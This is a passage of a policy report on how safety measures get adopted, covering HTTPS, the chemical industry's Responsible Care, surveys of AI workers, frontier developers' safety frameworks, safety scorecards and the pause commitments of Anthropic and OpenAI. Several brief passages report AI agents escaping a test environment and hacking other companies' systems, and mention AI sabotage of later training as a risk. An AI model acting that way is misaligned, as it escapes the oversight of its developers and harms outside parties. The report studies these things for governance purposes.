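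Little of this involved law, although the US government did order its own agencies to encrypt their public sites. Google had also begun in 2014 to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in search results, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed. But the order of events suggests that the changes reinforced each other. A browser maker that warned visitors about unencrypted sites while encryption was expensive would have annoyed millions of site owners. Such warnings were much easier to justify once encryption was free and took a few minutes to set up.

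A browser checks the certificate each time it opens an encrypted page, so a site owner can't just claim to have one. The evidence on harm is weak, because although encryption reliably hides the content of traffic, there is no long record of how much eavesdropping it has prevented. Criminals can also get free certificates for fake banking sites, because a certificate proves only who controls an address, not whether they are honest.

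### Responsible Care

American chemical companies started the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry for such events. The Chemical Manufacturers Association made the programme a condition of membership. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, with no outside check required. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member, but had never done so for poor performance.

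In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. Since 1987, federal law had required larger plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox used these reports up to 1996, covering 3,606 plants that belonged to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

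The companies that joined the programme polluted more than average for their branch of the industry, and they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members reduced theirs no faster after the programme began than before, while non-members' reductions sped up.

King and Lenox warn against concluding that the programme slowed its members' improvement. When they allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that analysis depends mostly on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed an effect. It is safer to conclude that members showed no sign of improving faster. King and Lenox suggest that membership gave companies some protection from criticism whether they improved or not. Barnett and King give this some support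 in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, where they found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory body.

Two later studies of 1988 to 2001 found that membership had opposite effects on pollution and accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different statistical method gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

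The accident effect is the best evidence in the programme's favour, but its size is very uncertain. The difference may arise because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, companies would have reason to follow shared advice on preventing accidents even if nobody enforced it. The studies didn't test this explanation.

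The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the programme's representative answered King and Lenox's criticism by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member had to be certified by an outside body. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists outside checks among the features of successful programmes and says a government report credited his research with helping to reform this one.

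The reform had no measurable benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but neither supports the belief that outside certification is enough.

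Responsible Care's certifiers examined a company's management system, whereas the auditors in Gujarat measured the pollution itself. A company can have an orderly system for managing pollution and still pollute. The American Chemistry Council, which now runs the programme, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) that nearly 1,200 facilities have had outside audits. Its members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2% since 2017, though the number of facilities reporting them has grown by 14%.

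### Whether cheaper measures and better measurement bring adoption

Some people who build tools for testing AI argue that technical work can itself lead institutions to adopt safety measures. Governments and customers can't demand a practice that nobody can measure, and companies resist one that costs too much. A researcher who makes a safety measure cheap, or makes its absence easy to see, may therefore do more for adoption than a lobbyist. The five cases partly support this argument.

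| Case | Cost to the adopter | Who checked | Consequence of not complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Almost none | Police and roadside observers | A fine | Use rose from 58% to 91% |
| Emergency braking | Equipment in every car | IIHS and NHTSA, from company reports | Bad publicity and lower ratings | All 20 carmakers met the target |
| HTTPS | Almost none after 2015 | The visitor's browser | A warning to every visitor | Rose from 58% to 81% of page loads in under three years |
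| Surgical checklist | A few minutes per operation | The hospital's own staff | Few, and none for a false tick | Near-universal on paper, no significant fall in deaths |
| Responsible Care | Set largely by the company | The company, then certifiers from 2005 | No expulsions in the first decade | No detectable benefit for emissions |

HTTPS best supports the argument, since a free and automatic tool removed the main obstacle. But low cost alone achieved little for seat belts, which most drivers ignored for years although they had already paid for them. The checklist was cheap too. In the first three cases, unlike the last two, someone other than the adopter could see whether the measure was really in place and impose consequences if it wasn't. The five cases were chosen for their good records, so this pattern deserves less confidence than a controlled comparison would.

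Measurements also have to capture the right thing and be easy for outsiders to compare. Ontario measured its checklist thoroughly and published the figures, but it was counting forms. In the chemical industry, the government published good emissions data throughout, yet King and Lenox needed elaborate statistics to compare companies. A customer or journalist could hardly have done the same. Carmakers' progress, by contrast, fitted into a table with one number for each company.

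For AI, this favours tools that let outsiders check a running system with little effort. Automated tests could reduce the weeks of skilled labour that a thorough evaluation can take. Secure computing environments could let auditors examine a model without being able to copy it, which would answer a common objection from developers. Platforms that many developers depend on, such as cloud providers and app stores, could warn users about products that fail a check, as browsers do for websites with invalid certificates. However, most AI risks don't yet have a check as reliable as the one for certificates.

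### Where AI is different

AI safety measures change much faster than brakes or seat belts. The carmakers had seven years to meet one fixed test, but people who misuse AI adapt to its safeguards, and each new model may need different ones. A pledge to install a particular filter could be out of date before the companies had finished carrying it out. Browser makers and certificate authorities have dealt with a similar problem in HTTPS by repeatedly replacing outdated encryption methods without asking each site to make a new promise. To follow this approach, AI companies would have to commit to keeping up with a standard that someone else revises, which is a much larger concession than accepting a fixed test.

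The worst AI harms are also rare or haven't happened. Car crashes are so common that researchers could measure the effect of automatic braking within a few years. Even data from 215,000 operations in Ontario left it unclear whether the surgical checklist had cut deaths by a fifth or not at all. If a safety measure halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 5%, the chance of ten years without one would rise from 35% to 60%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the measure worked. For the most severe risks, regulators will have to rely on tests and near misses.

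A safety measure can also make a frontier developer fall behind its rivals. Automatic braking made cars slightly more expensive, but it didn't delay a carmaker's next model by months. In the race models, losing speed deters adoption much more than losing money does. The car pledge is therefore a better guide to the adoption of cheap additions, such as filters, than to the adoption of long tests before release.

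Adoption should be easier to track among frontier AI developers because there are so few of them. The record for 20 carmakers fitted on one page, and there are fewer leading AI companies. A small industry can also police itself if it has official support. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators created to inspect one another's plants. Rees considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. There were few companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the institute as what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its own assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI developers are as few as the nuclear operators were, but they compete much harder. An AI industry body would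 also need to be able to report members to a regulator with similar powers.

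## Surveys and interviews on shared concern about AI risk

Carmakers and website owners adopted safety measures when outsiders could check on them and penalize them for refusing. AI might need less outside pressure, because many of the people who build it say it could be dangerous. If concern alone changed how people act, spreading it would be enough to get safety measures adopted. The evidence on this comes from statements that people in the field have signed and from what they tell researchers about their work.

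### What people in AI agree on

Companies, governments and charities published dozens of lists of AI ethics principles in the late 2010s. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 such documents. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half of them, but no principle appeared in all of them.

These lists leave the hard choices open. Two banks can endorse fairness and still disagree about whether a lending model should approve the same share of applicants from each ethnic group or have the same error rate for each. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) cites critics who think the shared vocabulary hides political and moral disagreements.

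In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement names no measures, so it's hard to say what a signatory would have to do to break it.

In the same month, Jonas Schuett and colleagues published a survey with much more specific questions. They asked 92 specialists from AI developers, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices, and 51 of them replied. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers could jointly halt work, reports that 98% of respondents agreed that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous ones.

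Frontier developers now commonly run such tests. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, note that OpenAI and Anthropic have also had outside organisations assess models before release. Pauses are much rarer. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. The specialists had wanted developers to stop earlier, when they detected a dangerous capability and before it did any damage.

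Testing and pausing had almost equal support in 2023, so the level of support can't explain why only testing became routine. A more likely explanation is that pausing slows a developer far more than testing does.

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of development across the industry. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter asks for the means to carry out a pause but doesn't call for one.

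The open letter from frontier lab employees had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement reproduced in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signature counts don't show how common the concern is, because they leave out employees who saw the letter and decided not to sign.

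The signatories write that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Many of the most worried people in the industry, including some of its leaders, therefore think that their worry isn't enough to make them slow down. The race models support this explanation, but it is also convenient for a company that doesn't want to slow down.

People who agree about the danger may still want different responses to it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Someone who signed that letter could find "Pacing the Frontier" far too weak.

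Specialists also haven't agreed on many practical questions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) separates problems that lack a scientific consensus from those where a consensus exists but companies don't apply it. More agreement could help with the first kind, but something other than disagreement stops companies from acting on the second.

### What stops people who are concerned

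Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Responsible AI is the industry's term for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers in mid-2022 and interviewed 21 of them about their ethical concerns at work.

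The ethics staff in the first study met little open opposition. Most colleagues were friendly and said they wanted to help. But the ethics staff usually couldn't require changes, and one former engineer said that no vice president would defend a team that got in the way of a launch. Some teams hardly knew the ethics staff existed. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

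An engineer in Widder and colleagues' study raised two concerns, with opposite results. He reported an error in software that simulated construction cranes, and the company investigated and corrected it because there had been several well-known crane accidents. On another project, he objected to rounding map coordinates in a way that could wrongly deny people insurance, and proposed that the program flag borderline properties for a further check. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. He was concerned both times, so his attitude can't explain the difference. The first employer wanted the problem solved, while the client on the second project didn't.

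Deadlines were another obstacle. Product managers decided how much time a team had, and many teams asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when any major change would delay the launch. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had better experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage. Deng and colleagues cite more recent interviews, from 2024 and 2025, in which staff said that short deadlines had limited them to superficial checks for bias.

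Companies also rewarded their staff for results that ethics work could reduce, such as revenue or the number of monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement said his team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by making it less engaging. He never saw proof that strong. When ethics staff recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. Frequent reorganisations made ethics work even harder. The same intern had three bosses in three months, and ethics staff who relied on personal relationships had to rebuild them after each reorganisation.

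Speaking up could also damage a career. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees said that Indian engineers on US H-1B work visas often have only a short time to find another job before they must leave the country. Participants also mentioned dependants, medical conditions and the fear of a bad reference. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) gives two prominent examples: Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru while she was trying to publish a paper on the harms of large language models, and Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams. Legal protection for whistleblowers may reduce such fears. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the signatures of *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day and counted 267 anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the total. They withheld their names even though their employers' leaders had signed the same letter, and their reasons aren't known.

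Some objections succeeded. One engineer refused to release a rushed update to hospital software and told his manager to discipline or fire him, and the company reconsidered. A researcher worried about software that identifies strangers by their faces persuaded his managers to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He told them the team didn't have the staff for the more ambitious project. Resignations had mixed results. One client cancelled a project after a contractor left, while another company hired someone else. Those who succeeded often did so because they were hard to replace or could present their concern as a business problem.

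### Policies on paper and in use

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. The earlier studies often found developers who had never thought of fairness or explainability as part of their job. Since about 2023, researchers have found more dedicated positions, written policies and regular fairness tests. In one study, Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Because the participants were the same, a change in who answered can't explain this result.

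But more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. The complaint still appears in the newest studies, even though concern and formal policies have grown.

The gap between having a policy and applying it is clearest among companies that use AI in regulated fields. Deng and colleagues describe studies of finance, healthcare and human resources in which organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely gave anyone the time or training to do it. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, Jacques Bughin found broad agreement that companies had responsible-AI policies, but also found that they struggled to apply published guidelines because these didn't correspond to specific stages of building a system.

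Even a team that does the test may not do it properly. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding what each one meant, and then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair. A survey would count such a team as an adopter, but the fidelity of its testing is close to zero. Audits can fail at a later stage. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 80% of auditors of algorithms said they had made recommendations that the client hadn't implemented. (The figure covers any auditor to whom this had happened, so it doesn't show how often clients ignore advice.)

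Surveys that ask executives whether they have a responsible-AI policy measure, at best, whether a policy exists in writing. It would be more revealing to ask how many releases the policy delayed, changed or stopped in the past year, and to compare the answers with each company's release records.

### Who answers the questions

Interviews are good at finding obstacles that an outsider wouldn't think of, but they can't measure how common those obstacles are. Widder and colleagues recruited through social media, programming forums and groups interested in software ethics, and they warn that their results don't show how widespread any concern is. Such a sample can mislead. Suppose 100 of 1,000 engineers have raised a serious concern that managers ignored. If 20% of those 100 answer a survey and only 2% of the others do, more than half of the 38 replies will describe an ignored concern, even though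 the true share is 10%.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may have missed the most secretive companies. The researchers also told participants about their interest in organisational barriers, which probably encouraged participants to talk about barriers.

Both studies relied mainly on people who already cared about ethics. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) likewise criticizes much of the earlier research for concentrating on "champions" of responsible AI, because the findings may not apply to their less motivated colleagues. A study in which nearly everyone is concerned can't show whether concern changes what people do. To find out, researchers would have to compare the products of more and less concerned teams with similar managers and deadlines.

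A broader survey is less flattering to developers. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2026) surveyed software developers in Silicon Valley about their ethics and workplaces. More than half of the 421 participants had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool that surveils citizens. The question was general, so some people may have had lawful or defensible restrictions in mind. Still, many participants must have reported both regret and a willingness to build such features, since both answers were so common.

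Deng and colleagues' review is limited by the weaknesses of the studies it covers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, only two used controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia. Most of the studies examined older kinds of AI. The reviewers call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where conditions may be very different. The evidence on obstacles is still mainly about ordinary technology companies, so applying it to frontier developers is partly guesswork.

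### What shared concern can still achieve

The best-known case against relying on principles is Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacks four things that make broad ethical principles effective in medicine: common aims and a duty to put the patient's interests first, a long history of professional norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

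Elizabeth Seger replied to this kind of criticism in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She conceded that principles are a poor starting point for detailed design rules, but thought they could be valuable for influencing the culture in which developers work.

Deng and colleagues' review gives each of them some support. Australian practitioners said that their government's voluntary AI ethics principles had made them more aware of fairness and transparency, as Seger would expect. The lack of practical methods may also be less severe than it was in 2019. Early studies found that teams rarely used fairness checklists, but a 2024 study describes data scientists and product managers adapting them to their own work. The lack of accountability remains a problem. One engineer interviewed by Widder and colleagues quoted the organisation's code of ethics to senior managers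 while trying to halt a job-matching project that didn't vet employers properly. The code didn't protect the engineer, and a director told them that their career in the aid sector was practically over. This case also fits the experiment in which showing developers a code of ethics had no detectable effect on their answers.

Principles can discourage some criticism. *Power and Play*, a study of how teams discuss AI ethics, cites earlier research suggesting that checklists can make any concern not listed seem illegitimate. A team that has completed its fairness checklist may find it harder to ask whether it should build the product at all.

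Shared concern may have more effect through law. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, and it was also the concern with the most developed regulation. European practitioners were more aware of responsible AI than others and often attributed this to EU rules, so law can create concern as well as result from it. Deng and colleagues found that companies wrote policies and created jobs when they expected regulation, before anyone enforced it. Staff who were already worried could then present safety work as preparation for the law, which managers took more seriously than ethical arguments.

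Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted regulation for this reason, especially regulation with financial penalties. They also hoped it would settle questions such as how accurate a model has to be for each group of users. Some feared that uniform rules could do harm, for instance by forcing every platform to collect demographic data about its users.

Concerned employees also have more influence as a group. One engineer told Widder and colleagues that managers may give in if they risk losing a large part of their staff. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly 1,000 people at the two companies urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Frontier developers compete hard for skilled staff, so such letters may have more influence there than in most industries, though employees give up much less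 by signing a letter than by resigning.

Relying on employees to press for safeguards would give priority to the risks they care about. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) finds that AI developers' values differ considerably from the public's. In a 2022 survey that Deng and colleagues describe, the American public gave more weight to privacy, transparency and accountability than practitioners did. The resulting safeguards may therefore neglect some of what users want.

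Agreement can also make new political demands easier to voice. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI wrote a letter calling on developers to work together to "pace the frontier", a phrase the employees had used in July (New York State Assembly, 2026). Several chief executives also called for slower development that month. The employees' call did not lead to the three laws, which already existed. But a legislator can more easily demand a coordinated slowdown once more than a thousand of the developers' own staff have asked for the means to carry one out.

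## Voluntary adoption by frontier developers

The companies whose employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" have been making safety promises since 2023, mostly without any legal duty to do so. Researchers can count these promises, and several groups publish grades for the companies. It is much harder to find out whether the companies keep their promises, particularly when a rival is catching up.

### The spread of safety frameworks

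At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had one, more than double the number at the start of the year (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). Independent experts write this regular review of the science with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations. In the next edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that most risk management is still voluntary, although a few governments have begun to require parts of it.

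Most of the rules in a framework take effect only when tests show that a model may have a dangerous ability. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each found that they couldn't rule out that a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. All three reported adding tighter security, deployment controls and live monitoring. This is the best evidence that frameworks change what companies do, though it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic (2026) writes that it could introduce its safeguards at reasonable cost. This fits the race models, in which the measures that spread most easily are those that cost money but barely slow a developer down.

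Anthropic also credits its framework with starting a trend, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar ones. OpenAI's first version appeared in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's. But governments were asking developers for safety policies in the same period, so Anthropic's example may not be the only reason the other companies adopted theirs.

How much harm these safeguards prevent is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers given ten tries could get malicious instructions past a model's defences about half the time. If the tries were independent, each one would fail about 93% of the time, so a safeguard that looks strong in a single test can still be weak against a persistent attacker.

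There is even less evidence on compliance. A count of published frameworks doesn't show how many companies follow them. To check, an outsider would need to know when a company ran each test, what the results were and what managers then decided. Developers publish some of this in reports on their models, but they choose what to include.

### Scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Reviewers' grades correspond to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The table shows the overall result and three of the six areas. "Existential safety" concerns how companies prepare for AI that could threaten humanity.

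| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
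| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Letter grades make some small differences look large. On the usual American scale a C+ begins at 2.3, so OpenAI, which had a C+ in the winter edition, missed it this time by 0.02. The gap between the top three and the others is larger, and the best score is eight times the worst. Rankings can also change quickly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

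Every company in the index received its lowest or joint lowest grade in existential safety, which covers whether it has shown how it would control the systems it hopes to build. The top three companies did best on sharing information about their safety work with the public.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, looked only at the frameworks. In 2025 it scored 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The best score was 35% and the worst 8%. A company that combined every good practice in the industry would still have scored less than 60%, so scoring higher would require practices that none of the developers had adopted. For instance, the companies generally set no numerical limit on the risk they would accept.

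Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose about their models, from the training data to the effects on users. In the 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't mean every company became more secretive.

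In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies promised the Biden administration that they would, among other things, test models before release and protect model parameters from theft. For the 2025 study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues wrote a scoring guide for each promise and applied it to what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was only slightly above 50%. For protecting model parameters, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

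Those zeros illustrate the scorecards' main weakness. A company that protects its parameters well may say little about how, since the details would help a thief, and it then gets the same mark as a company with no protection. A company can also raise its score by publishing a better document without changing its product. The Future of Life Institute's index draws on more than documents, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that even its scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

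None of the four scorecards compares its grades with a record of actual harm. Anthropic and OpenAI, which lead the 2026 index, were also the companies whose models broke into outside systems during tests that year. These incidents don't make the index worthless, because the two companies build some of the most capable models and test them heavily, so they have more opportunities for such failures and more chances to notice them. But customers can't infer from a high grade that an accident is unlikely.

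### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

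Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What AI systems could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
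| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its current filters, access controls and security | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend current protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | Make the same case for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security | It doesn't say |
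| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later AI systems | Report on the systems' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong case that the systems won't commit sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of leading research teams | Keep central records of critical development work, research better security and get an outside review | Make a strong case that neither hostile states, company insiders nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe | It expects only to "lead the industry" in reducing risk |

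Anthropic's own plan most closely matches the company's recommendation where the safeguards already exist. For the most powerful systems, the company recommends protection against attackers backed by leading states but doesn't promise to provide that protection alone.

Anthropic gives three reasons. First, its test results were ambiguous. Models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but those results don't show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but its result was also unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Second, governments were less interested in safety than Anthropic had hoped. Third, it believes that some of the safeguards it once planned may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cites the research organisation RAND, which considers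 security against the most capable state attackers currently unachievable and thinks it would probably require help from national security agencies.

These reasons rest on Anthropic's argument that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. This could leave the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation hasn't arisen yet and says it wanted to change the policy before it did.

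In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, defends the company's move away from hard commitments. He expects the move to upset some people. But he says the original promise was weaker than many readers had assumed, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and earlier versions specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

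This is a good defence against the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also strengthens the critics' case against voluntary promises. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and a company that can rewrite the promise at that point hasn't really bound itself. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. If one developer's framework can encourage others to write their own, weakening it may encourage them to weaken theirs.

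Anthropic's argument about rivals also needs more support than the company gives it. Gan's race model counts against it, because one developer's restraint lowered the chance of catastrophe in the model even without a common rule. However, Gan treats all developers as equally careful, so his model leaves out Anthropic's main reason for staying at the frontier, that its presence makes the industry safer. That may be true of Anthropic, but every developer can give the same reason, including those that wrongly believe it of themselves. If they all act on it, none of them will pause.

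The new policy adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. It calls these goals public targets rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to lower one merely because it has missed it. For some highly capable models, outside experts must review the Risk Report, with access to a version that has few or no redactions. In February 2026 none of Anthropic's models required such a review, but the company was already running trial reviews.

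Anthropic will choose these reviewers, as Gujarat's factories once chose their auditors. Unlike those auditors, the reviewers are supposed to have no major conflicts of interest, and their findings will be public, so a lenient review could damage their reputation. But nobody repeats part of their work to check it, and such checks were central to Gujarat's reform.

Anthropic also makes some commitments that depend on competitors, saying it will follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a reason to take such commitments seriously, since it shows that restraint can hold when each firm expects it of the other. But the firms have to see what their rivals are doing, and AI developers mostly can't. Unless someone can verify safeguards across companies, Anthropic may never be confident enough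 for these commitments to apply.

The changelog in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists nine versions since 2023, five of them from 2026. Frequent changes are understandable in a field that moves this fast, but they make it much harder for outsiders to check whether the company is following its policy.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards but lets OpenAI relax them if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

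OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected system raises the danger for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If anyone can get the same help elsewhere, a strict filter burdens honest users without stopping malicious ones.

Whether that's right depends on how many refused users would switch providers. In the earlier example, 100 would-be misusers are spread evenly over five providers, four of which use a block that stops 90% of attempts. If one of the four drops its block, the number who succeed rises from 28 to 46 if refused users give up, and from 64 to 73 if half of them try an unprotected provider. If they all switch, the number doesn't rise, because all 100 already succeed. OpenAI's clause would allow only a partial relaxation, so the increases would be smaller. The company would still need to know what share of refused users switch before it could say the extra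 risk was negligible, and it has a commercial interest in assuming the share is high.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other. It offers much less protection when the rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguard would then meet the requirement. In that case the clause depends on OpenAI's judgement about overall risk.

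In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) are more worried about who makes that judgement. They sorted each provision by how strongly it binds the people who use it, from "allow" through "encourage" and "request" to "demand", and found none in the "demand" category. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's chief executive appoints its members, can decide without it and can reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the chief executive could release even more dangerous systems, especially if other developers do so.

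They also compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk from the academic literature. OpenAI prioritises evaluating biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, which fall into three of the 24 categories. OpenAI says it chose these dangers because they meet criteria that include being plausible, measurable and severe. That is a reasonable way to design a policy on catastrophic harm, and other policies can deal with matters such as discrimination.

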